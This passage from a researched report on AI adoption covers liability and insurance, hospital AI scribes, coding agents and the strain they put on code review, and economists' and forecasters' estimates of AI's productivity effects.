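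The experiment measured managers' intentions just after they had read about new rules, when they were probably thinking about the rules' costs. It also predates ChatGPT, and many firms have since faced pressure from staff and competitors to adopt AI, which could outweigh worries about regulation. The result supports the idea that legal risk discourages managers, but it doesn't show how many systems a firm would abandon.

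The claim that missing insurance slows adoption has less support. CSIS argues that an activity many businesses cannot insure is "effectively prohibited" for them, and its main example is the 2012 sanctions that cut Iranian oil tankers off from insurance. But nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have insurance, while no general rule requires companies to insure their chatbots. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends Fathom's idea of licensing independent organisations to verify AI systems.

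The exclusions also came too late to explain most of the stalled pilots in the evidence so far. They took effect in January 2026, after the MIT research, Deloitte's main survey and the delays in English hospitals. They also matter little to public bodies, since the US government generally pays its own claims and the NHS has a state-run scheme for clinical negligence.

AI adoption has grown while insurers have been filing exclusions for the policies that contractors buy. A survey by the software company ServiceTitan, which Rosanes cites, found that 38 percent of commercial contractors saw a measurable effect from AI in 2026, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Many contractors may not know about the exclusions, and growth might have been faster without them. Companies also kept moving their business online during the 20 years that cyber insurance took to mature.

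Some people argue the opposite, that clear liability would speed up adoption by building trust. In the chatbot example, the lawyers objected because they could not tell whether the chance of a claim was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. If court decisions and claims data showed it was 1 in 1,000, they could approve the project, even though the firm would still have to pay for its mistakes. Buyers may also trust a vendor more if it has to pay for its mistakes. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in 2025 that adoption is "stronger and faster" where companies govern AI well.

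That is an opinion from someone whose employer sells insurance. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90 percent wanted cover for AI risks and over two-thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it. This shows demand for insurance, but not that the buyers would use more AI if they had it. The historical evidence is mixed. The US nuclear industry grew after a 1957 law settled who would pay for an accident, but that law also capped operators' liability, so it is a better argument for limited liability than for strict liability. Insurance might also speed up adoption without making it safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to improve their customers' security.

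Researchers could test these arguments by comparing AI use in states that approved many exclusions with use in states that approved few, if they could find out which insurers actually attached them. They could also use the delay to the AI Act to compare high-risk uses in Europe with similar uses elsewhere. Connecticut has planned a more deliberate trial, which the University of Connecticut will evaluate. From July 2027 the state can license up to five organisations to verify AI systems, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it. Participation is voluntary and the most careful companies will probably join first, so the evaluators will need to compare them with similar companies that stayed out.

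## Two tools that spread quickly: hospital note-taking and coding agents

Two kinds of AI spread widely while lawyers and insurers were still arguing about who pays for mistakes. Hospitals gave thousands of doctors software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, and software companies gave their developers agents that write code. Both tools needed few approvals from outside the organisations that used them, so they help test how much of the delay elsewhere comes from such approvals. Both spread faster than the chest-scan tools in English hospitals. But doctors who save time on notes see few extra patients, and developers who write far more code release only a little more software.

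### Why a note-taker needs no clearance

An AI scribe records a consultation with the patient's consent, and a language model turns the recording into a draft note, which the doctor edits and signs. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears software only if it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including administrative software and software that stores or displays patient records without interpreting them for diagnosis or treatment. Vendors describe their scribes as documentation tools, which usually keeps them exempt. A scribe that also suggested a diagnosis could lose the exemption, even if it used the same model.

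NHS England defines the boundary differently in its April 2025 guidance, which treats plain transcription as probably outside the device rules but a product that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation as probably a medical device. The guidance asks for such products to be registered with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, in at least the lowest-risk class. Nearly every modern scribe summarises conversations, and *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation of a rollout in England, notes that the tools also draft referral and discharge letters and can fill in the patient record.

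That requirement is lighter than it sounds, because in the lowest class the manufacturer declares that its own product meets the rules and no outside body checks. The hospital or practice has more work to do, because it has to assess clinical safety and data protection itself, as the trusts buying chest-scan AI did. In June 2025 NHS England warned that clinicians were widely using scribes that did not comply.

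### How fast hospitals adopted it

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 63 percent of the American hospitals that keep their records in Epic, the country's largest record system, had adopted an AI scribe by June 2025 (1,744 of 2,784). Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reported that 68 percent of health systems in a later survey had adopted AI note-taking. Adoption had grown 62 percent in a year, which implies a rate of about 42 percent the year before.

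The 63 percent figure overstates use because a hospital counted as an adopter if its parent organisation had installed a scribe anywhere or was still installing one. Figures for individual doctors vary a lot. *Beyond human ears* describes one large system where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million consultations in 14 months, an average of about 26 a month per physician, or little more than one per working day.

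The Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital group, had much heavier use of its AI scribe. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) describes how the clinic trained and connected over 4,000 clinicians in just under 16 weeks, starting in March 2025. After comparing several products in a pilot, the clinic tied the vendor's contract to milestones for the number of clinicians connected, ran live training three times a day and set up a senior group whose job included removing obstacles. Of 6,130 eligible clinicians, 4,826 (79 percent) have used the scribe at least once.

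After a year, established users, meaning those with at least 50 uses, were recording 70 percent of their eligible consultations. That figure leaves out anyone who gave up early, and some of the paper's authors work for the vendor. Still, the rollout took about a quarter of the time the English trusts needed to get from announcement to live use, and this product also had to connect to patient records.

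### What the trials found

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that randomly assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla or no scribe for two months. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Afshar and Baumann randomised the date on which 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin got a scribe made by Abridge, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* summarises a larger, non-randomised study at several sites, which compared changes among clinicians who adopted a scribe with changes among those who did not.

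| Study | Change in time spent on notes | Share of work done with the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA, Nabla | 9.5% less | 30% of visits |
| UCLA, DAX Copilot | 1.7% less (not significant) | 34% of visits |
| Wisconsin, Abridge | About 20 minutes less per eight-hour day | 71% of notes |
| Multi-site, not randomised | About 16 minutes less per day (10%) | Largest savings above 50% of visits |

The effect at UCLA was small partly because the doctors rarely used the tools. If all of Nabla's saving came from the 30 percent of visits in which doctors switched it on, it cut note time in those visits by about 32 percent. That is close to the 28 percent, or 73 seconds a patient, that *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found by comparing emergency visits with and without a scribe. Doctors in the emergency study chose when to use the scribe and may have picked the simpler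 cases. The same calculation for DAX gives only 5 percent, so the product may matter too, though the confidence intervals for the two products overlap.

Wisconsin recruited only clinicians who were willing to use the tool, which probably contributed to the high use there. There is less evidence that scribes reduce doctors' evening work. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) gives the Wisconsin saving in after-hours work as 30 minutes. When Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 3 percent of observations, which resulted from converting the records to a standard day, the saving fell to 11 minutes and was no longer significant. The multi-site study also found no significant change in after-hours work.

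Clinicians do feel better. Burnout scores in Wisconsin fell by 20 percent, and the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56 to 35 percent. Scores also improved at UCLA. Everyone knew whether they had the tool, so some of the improvement may come from enthusiasm. But the hospitals bought the tool mainly to relieve clinicians, and keeping a doctor is worth a lot to them.

Little of the saved time turned into extra appointments. Clinicians in the multi-site study saved sixteen minutes a day, or more than an hour a week, but saw only about half a patient more per week. The clinic's schedule, the number of rooms and the doctors' wish to leave on time all limit how many patients doctors see. EMJ's *AI-Scribe Shows Major NHS Benefits* reports a larger effect from an NHS England-sponsored study at nine London sites, where appointments were 8 percent shorter and emergency departments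 saw 13 percent more patients per shift. Emergency departments usually have patients waiting, so clinicians there can more easily use the saved time to see more of them.

### Three explanations for the speed

Exemption from device clearance can't explain the differences between American hospitals, because it applies to all of them. Three other explanations are that mistakes in notes do little harm, doctors want the tool, and it is easy to buy.

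Scribes make mistakes often enough to matter. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs) in August 2025, found that 141 of them (14 percent) were using scribes. Of those users, 32 percent saw errors often or always, and 14 percent reported errors with significant or critical implications. Doctors in the UCLA trial also noticed clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally".

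These errors are tolerable because the doctor can easily catch them. The doctor was in the room a few minutes earlier and only has to compare the draft with memory, whereas someone checking a fund document has to go back to the source. The review burden is therefore lighter than the one Ahuja measured in finance, but the check works only if busy doctors keep reading the drafts.

Demand from doctors helped. Merlino and colleagues credit it with most of the rapid uptake across the industry, and nearly all of the ten clinicians interviewed after the Wisconsin trial said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if the hospital took the scribe away. Adoption was 73 percent among the quarter of American hospitals with the most work per member of staff and 62 percent among the quarter with the least, a modest difference. But doctors at UCLA left the scribe off in about two-thirds of visits,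 and 46 percent of the British GPs had no plans to use one.

Many hospitals found scribes easy to buy and install. Epic's marketplace listed 12 scribes in June 2025, and three products accounted for more than 80 percent of installations. PYMNTS's *Ambient AI Redefines Clinical Productivity at Scale* argues that building scribes into Epic removes the integration work that slowed earlier hospital software. The English networks had to do that work separately for each trust. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* describes an American academic health system that switched on its scribe for thousands of clinicians on a single date.

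But being easy to buy did not guarantee adoption. All the hospitals in the American count used Epic, yet after adjustment for size, finances and workload, adoption was 70 percent among non-profit hospitals, 45 percent among government-owned ones and 29 percent among for-profit ones. Public purchasing rules could explain some of the gap for government hospitals. The for-profit figure covers only about 330 hospitals, and because the researchers assigned each hospital its parent's decision, one or two large chains could account for the low rate.

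Money mattered too. Adoption was 58 percent among hospitals with the weakest operating margins and about 68 percent among those in the top half. Some hospitals could also pay for AI scribes out of an existing budget. Wisconsin had been paying for remote human scribes, and after the trial the number of clinicians using them fell from 250 to 35. That cut costs by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who stopped. It is easier for a manager to get a new tool approved when it replaces an existing expense than when the manager has to forecast savings.

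All of these hospitals went through some form of approval. Wisconsin's project team needed committee approvals, consent forms and a written plan for escalating problems, and Cleveland ran a pilot before it signed up its whole outpatient staff. The approvals were internal, and the leaders who wanted the tool could speed them up. Some of the risk now comes after approval because, as Afshar and Baumann point out, the vendor can change the scribe without notice. The Wisconsin team therefore tests every two weeks whether the pattern of notes has drifted.

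The best-supported explanation is that doctors wanted the tool, could easily check its work, and often worked in hospitals whose record system already had a place for it. Not needing outside clearance probably helped in the United States, but it is hard to tell how much, since British GPs faced only a light registration rule and many still had no interest.

### Coding agents and the checks already in place

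A coding agent reads a codebase, edits files and runs programs to complete a task that a developer describes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) calls software "by far the most advanced application" of generative AI. Adoption figures depend on whether they count people or firms. In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, over 70 percent of developers reported using AI every day. McKinsey found that about two in ten organisations are scaling coding agents, rising to 31 percent among those with more than $1 billion in revenue.

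The figures are compatible. Stack Overflow's figure includes chatbots and tools that only finish a line of code, and developers can use AI daily at a company that has not rolled anything out. Many of McKinsey's respondents also work for organisations that write little software. McKinsey found coding agents no further along than other AI agents, and far behind chatbots, which 47 percent are scaling. So coding agents have spread quickly among developers but more slowly across the economy.

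Coding agents could spread quickly because software teams had built a system for catching bad code long before AI could write any. A developer works on a separate copy of the code, saves each set of changes as a "commit", and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main version. Automated tests run the new code, and a colleague reads it and asks for any corrections before approving it. If a fault appears later, the team can revert the change. An agent's work can go through the same checks as a person's, so a company does not have to design a new approval process before it starts using agents.

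That safeguard is weaker than it looks in open-source software, where anyone can propose a change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects. About 61 percent had no recorded review, and most of the rest had been reviewed only by other AI agents. People left a recorded review on 5,350, or 16 percent. The true share may be higher because maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, but the records don't show that a person checked the code in the other cases.

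### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on how coding agents affect code review comes from one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software firm whose technology chief told developers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover AI use and 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

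Output per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. By this estimate, output rose about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use, to about one and a half times the old level. The rest of the doubling happened across all developers at once in early 2026, and it is impossible to tell from the data how much of it AI caused.

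Even the smaller figure is uncertain. A simple version of the comparison gives an average gain of 42 percent, while two methods designed for cases where people adopt a tool at different times give 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think those two methods understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, though this may be because productive developers use more AI. Gains were 44 percent in newer parts of the codebase and a non-significant 12 percent in older ones, which may help explain why an earlier experiment found experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower with AI.

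The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured the added code's value to customers.

Reviewers then had far more to read. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

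| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People wrote about two-thirds more reviews with comments than before, because the 21 percent applies to three times as many pull requests. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging, after allowing for size and author. Late in the period the company began to let AI reviewers approve some changes automatically.

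The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is the strongest evidence that quality held up. But this coarse measure captures only faults that somebody notices soon and can trace to one change, so it misses undiscovered security holes and code that works but is hard to maintain. Because total output grew, the number of reverts per developer still rose by about 40 percent. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

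Reviewers elsewhere may be working harder than those at He and colleagues' company, where AI-written and human-written code went through about the same number of review rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. Reviewers at a company where everyone has to meet an output target might well ask for fewer corrections.

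### From code to releases to users

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main code-sharing website, and compared each one who adopted AI with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The figures below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

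| Measure | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases, which are packaged versions of the software for people to use, rose by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like a left and a right shoe. The estimate is 0.25, so extra code does little to make up for scarce human effort.

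For a single stage, the model is Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where X is the code coming in, H is human effort and the exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. The equal weights are only for illustration. If X and H both start at 1, doubling X alone raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying X by ten raises output by 26 percent, which is about the most that more code alone can add.

The number of releases may understate the improvement. If pull requests rise to 2.5 times their old level and releases to only 1.3 times, the average release contains nearly twice as many proposed changes, which may make some releases better. The study has no direct measure of quality, but it does track whether people use the new software. New apps have appeared faster since mid-2025, with sharp increases on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months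 did not rise on any of the four marketplaces studied. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

Whether review, release or demand is now the limit seems to depend on who is writing the software. At He and colleagues' company, review was the constraint managers could see, and they loosened it by letting software do more of the checking. That option weakens the ceiling in the weak-link model, which assumes that people keep doing the stages they do now. The researchers told MIT Sloan they expect better AI to ease the later bottlenecks. Some of that easing will come from better automated review and some from companies accepting less human review, but a count of merged changes doesn't show how much comes from each.

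For public apps, weak demand seems to be a bigger constraint than slow review. Faster review would put more apps in the stores, but the recent growth in new apps has not increased use. Demirer and colleagues cannot say whether the new apps are poor or people need longer to find them. If people need time, use should rise over the next year or two even if the tools don't change.

Software that a company writes for its own use would not appear in app stores or public release counts. McKinsey found that 32 percent of organisations had decided against buying at least one piece of software because they could build it with coding agents. Such a program has a user before anyone writes it, so demand is less of a problem. Someone still has to review and maintain it, though, and the company has no vendor to do either. Cost has been a smaller obstacle so far. Spending on Claude Code, the main agent at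 He and colleagues' company, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, or about $19 per pull request, and about one in ten of McKinsey's respondents said costs had limited their use of coding agents.

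## What slow adoption implies for forecasts

Developers who adopted coding agents wrote far more code but released only about 30 percent more software. Forecasters face a similar gap when they estimate AI's effect on a whole economy. Organisations may not let AI do everything it could, so forecasters have to guess how much organisations will allow. Stalled pilots are direct evidence on that question, but much weaker evidence of how capable AI systems will become. Forecasters who treat the two questions as one can produce estimates that are too high or too low.

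### Where adoption enters the calculation

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu circulated a calculation that many later forecasters have adapted, and he published it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It uses Hulten's theorem, under which a technology that makes some tasks cheaper raises total factor productivity by roughly those tasks' share of GDP multiplied by the average cost saving on them. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

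Acemoglu started with an estimate that AI could help with tasks worth 19.9 percent of the economy. He assumed that only 23 percent of that work, or 4.6 percent of the economy, would be profitable to hand to AI within ten years. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, so it may not suit language models. He put the saving in labour costs at 27 percent, the average from early experiments with call-centre staff and people doing writing tasks. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the saving in total cost is 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percent a year.

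Doubling the share of tasks to 9.2 percent doubles the gain to 1.32 percent, so the forecast depends heavily on a number nobody can observe yet. The formula does not include approvals. The 23 percent figure is about whether AI is cheaper than a person, and a firm that finds AI cheaper can still spend a year in legal review.

A forecaster who accounts for approvals has to decide whether they delay projects or end them. Suppose adoption rises in a straight line from zero to 4.6 percent over ten years. If every project is a year late, adoption reaches nine-tenths of that level by the end and the gain is 0.59 percent. If approvals permanently stop half the projects, the gain is 0.33 percent. In England's chest-scan programme, projects were delayed rather than ended, since the number of trusts using the tools rose from 24 to 43 in seven months. On that evidence, approvals would lower a ten-year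 forecast by a tenth and a two-year forecast by much more.

### Forecasts since 2024

Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) updates Acemoglu's two factors using later studies and counts a wider range of occupations. It forecasts a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035. At Acemoglu's 14.4 percent saving, that would require AI to affect about 10 percent of economic activity instead of his 4.6 percent.

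*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reaches a far larger forecast with the same framework. It reports experiments in which newer models raised people's productivity on consulting, data analysis and management tasks more than older ones did, and extends that trend for ten years. Multiplying the 19.9 percent of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent gives about 20 percent, or 30 times Acemoglu's figure.

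The larger productivity effect accounts for a factor of about six and a half. Leaving out the 23 percent adds another factor of more than four, because it assumes that by the tenth year firms will use AI for every task it can help with. The calculation also treats a productivity boost as a cost saving. Workers who produce 175 percent more per hour cost about 64 percent less per unit of output, and no saving can exceed 100 percent. Using 64 percent instead lowers the forecast to about 7 percent, or somewhat more if firms shift work towards the tasks that AI has made cheap. Restoring the 23 percent lowers it to about 1.7 percent, close to Penn Wharton's figure.

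Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) model a different constraint in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), their model lets AI automate the production of both goods and ideas, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the work that people still do holds back the rest. Demirer and colleagues found this kind of "weak link" between code and releases. A committee that meets once a month is also a weak link, even if AI speeds up the work it reviews.

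| Forecast | Assumption about adoption | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Firms use AI for 23% of the tasks it could help with | 0.66% over ten years |
| Penn Wharton, September 2025 | AI affects more occupations | 1.5% by 2035 |
| *Scaling Laws*, December 2025 | Firms use AI for every task it could help with | About 20% over ten years |
| Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | The share of firms using AI rises from 69% to 75% | 1.4% over three years |
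| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | Automation spreads much as it has in the past | Output 4% higher by 2040, 19% by 2060 |

The executives' forecast of productivity gains at their own firms averages nearly half a percent a year, about seven times Acemoglu's rate, although nine in ten of them had seen no effect on productivity. They may know about systems that are nearly ready, but they may also be too optimistic, as Deloitte's respondents probably were about their pilots.

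Research in other fields also relies on these assumptions. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses AI's effect on growth to estimate emissions. It surveys published estimates of that effect, which vary widely, and uses half of the central estimate from Acemoglu's 2025 work to be cautious. If the adoption share in that work is too low, the error carries over to the climate estimate.

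Most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and Acemoglu expects complex work to be harder to hand over. *Bridging Distant Ideas* gives this as one reason his estimate is modest. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the estimate leaves out the most important effects, and objects that he dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence when even a modest change in how research is done could double productivity growth. Research is a small part of GDP, so a formula that weights tasks by their share of GDP gives it little weight, even if its results later change every other industry.

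### Why faster progress can keep firms piloting

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* by Gaurav Tewari shows how better prospects for AI can lead a sensible firm to put off using it, so adoption may not rise as AI improves.

In Tewari's model, a firm has one possible use for AI and can deploy it now or next year. If it deploys now, it pays the deployment cost and starts earning immediately, but it captures only part of any later progress because its system is built around today's AI. If it runs a pilot, it earns nothing but learns skills that will make a later system more valuable. It can also wait, spending nothing and learning nothing. After a pilot or a wait, the firm sees next year's AI and deploys only if that is profitable. In each year that the system runs, its surplus is the value of the use case times the firm's capability times the level of the AI.

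Suppose the use-case value, the firm's capability, the discount factor and today's AI level are all 1. Deployment costs 1.5 and does not raise the firm's capability, and a deployed system captures 0.3 of later AI progress. A pilot costs 0.3 and raises the firm's capability by 0.2. Next year's AI level will be either 2 or 4, with equal probability.

- **Deploy:** the firm earns 1 this year and pays 1.5, a loss of 0.5. Next year the AI level averages 3, an improvement of 2, of which the system captures 0.6. It therefore earns 1.6, and the total is 1.1.
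- **Wait:** next year the firm earns 2 or 4 and pays 1.5, which leaves 0.5 or 2.5. The average is 1.5.
- **Pilot:** the firm's capability is now 1.2, so next year it earns 2.4 or 4.8 and pays 1.5, which leaves 0.9 or 3.3. The average is 2.1, and subtracting the cost of the pilot gives 1.8.

| Next year's AI level | Progress captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | **1.8** | 1.5 |
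| 1 or 1.5 | 0.3 | **0.575** | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.8 | **2.1** | 1.8 | 1.5 |

A firm deploys today if AI progress is slow, because it has little to wait for, but runs a pilot if progress is fast. Someone counting deployments might conclude that the firm running a pilot is stuck because of bad management or approval delays.

In the third row, the firm can swap in new models easily, so it captures more of the progress. Deploying beats piloting once the share it captures exceeds 0.65. Approvals can affect this share. A security review that covers one version of a model lowers it, because the review has to start again when the supplier releases the next version. The share rises if the review covers a whole service, including its updates. Hospital scribes work this way, since vendors can improve them without a new approval.

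If cheaper approvals cut the cost of deployment from 1.5 to 0.5, all three options gain exactly 1.0, because in this example the firm eventually pays the cost whichever it chooses. The pilot therefore remains the best option. That can change if the firm can also scrap its first system and build another next year, a possibility Tewari leaves out. Deploying is then worth only 1.4 at a cost of 1.5, but 3.0 at a cost of 0.5, against 2.8 for a pilot. So a faster approval process would shorten piloting mainly if it also made systems quick to replace.

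It is uncertain how much of the real delay this explains. Tewari's numbers and the ones above are illustrative, and a model with two dates can account for a one-year delay but not for a pilot that lasts four years. Tewari also leaves competitors out of the model, though he remarks that they reduce the value of waiting. In the example, deploying is better than waiting if a year's delay costs the firm more than 0.7 in lost business. Tewari cites research by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms with more staff exposed to generative AI cut their investment after late 2022, and who attribute this partly to the value of waiting. However, the reasons for stalled pilots that Madrona published do not include "waiting for better models". Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software, and discloses that he may hold investments affected by the subject.

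The model's main lesson for forecasters is that a low conversion rate during rapid progress could be followed by a burst of deployment when progress slows or when firms learn to build systems they can upgrade. Forecasts that extend today's rate in a straight line would miss that burst.

### What forecasters make of slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case that diffusion will be slow in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do not expect the effects to be small. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. Factories needed decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. They expect safety requirements to keep adoption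 slow in high-stakes uses, and think this is mostly good. They also note that a technology can reach many people while changing little of their work. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI in 2024, but by the estimate they cite it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

Much of the evidence from pilots supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The English trusts needed more than a year to install a tool that someone else had already built and paid for, and most staff with access to AI tools use them for minutes a day. The quick rollouts of the Cleveland Clinic's scribe and the Pentagon's chatbot are harder to reconcile with their view. They could reasonably answer that these tools fit into existing work and that the large gains come from redesigning it, but then the decades-long lag applies to only some uses of AI.

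Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects adoption to be fast but not instant. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described two steep curves, one for what the models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. He accepts that approvals matter, because a large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve a coding agent before thousands of developers can use it, while a start-up can begin the same day. He thinks this delays large companies by months or a few years.

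AI companies' revenue is the best evidence for Amodei's view, because customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eight-fold in early 2026. Growth has since become less even. Fortune reported in December, in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been roughly unchanged for two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly. Revenue can also grow without AI spreading to new kinds of work. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose twenty-fold. Amodei also has an interest in the forecast, since his company sells AI.

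Patel used to draw a different conclusion from slow adoption. In a December 2025 essay, he dismissed diffusion lags as an excuse for models that weren't good enough. If an AI system could do an employee's job, he argued, companies would adopt it faster than they hire people, because it could read all the firm's files in minutes and hiring a person is risky. By this reasoning, a stalled pilot is evidence that the model isn't good enough. Ahuja's finance experiment fits this view, since the tools that passed a demonstration and then failed were inaccurate or inconsistent. Madrona's survey is harder to reconcile with it, since about three times as many managers gave security, privacy or compliance as their top reason for dropping a pilot as gave a disappointing product.

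Patel has since shortened his timeline, largely because of how quickly AI has advanced in mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Mathematics is a good test of capability but a poor test of adoption, because proofs don't have to go through corporate purchasing and a computer can often check them. Patel argued earlier, however, that capable enough systems will not have to wait long for customers. Pethokoukis (2026) disagrees in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, arguing that a new record for how long a model can work alone will not by itself persuade companies to hand work over.

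Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI agents, has one of the longer timelines among people who work closely with the technology. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, produces systems better than any human expert before 2029. His timeline depends much more on limits to AI's capabilities than on slow approvals. AI research needs computing power and experiments as well as ideas, so more and faster researchers alone may not speed it up much. Many jobs also depend on skills that existing tests barely measure, such as keeping a long project coherent. Halving approval times would therefore probably not change his median much. Although he is sceptical of early dates, Erdil expects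 very rapid growth once AI can do nearly all work.

Expert surveys show how easily people confuse when AI will be able to do work with when it will be adopted. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be much later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Respondents may have been thinking about how slowly workplaces change, but they were asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, so neither date is a forecast of adoption.

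The median expert on a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute panel expected generative AI to assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024. If a task's share of work hours roughly matches its share of GDP, applying Acemoglu's 14.4 percent saving to 18 percent of work would give a gain of about 2.6 percent, nearly four times his forecast in about half the time. An hour counts as assisted even if the tool helped only a little, so the real saving could be much smaller. Both surveys predate the advances of 2026 that changed Patel's mind.

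### Ways around a stalled pilot

Even if most pilots at established organisations stall, AI could still spread quickly by other routes, such as through new firms. A start-up that designs its work around AI has no old systems to connect and few people who can refuse. If such firms began with 1 percent of an industry and doubled their share every year, they would have 32 percent after five years, even if every pilot at their older competitors failed. But few firms double for that long, and new firms have the most trouble entering industries with strict approvals. A new bank needs a licence, and a new medical-device company needs clearance. Small firms are also the least able to survive an uninsured claim. New firms are therefore more likely to spread AI despite slow incumbents in software, marketing or translation than in hospitals.

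Staff also use AI without any pilot or permission. Acemoglu's formula counts tasks, so it includes a letter that an employee drafts with a personal chatbot. A forecaster who estimates adoption from official deployments will therefore underestimate it for writing and research. The error should be small for payments or patient records, which personal accounts can rarely access.

The third route matters most for long-range forecasts. AI companies use their own systems to do AI research, so no outside buyer has to run a tender or negotiate a contract.

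### AI research inside AI companies

Researchers disagree about how much AI speeds up AI development, the subject of a workshop described in *When AI Builds AI* by Toner, Beers and colleagues. Some observers see AI companies' growing use of their own models as a sign that fully automated research is coming and could rapidly accelerate progress, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

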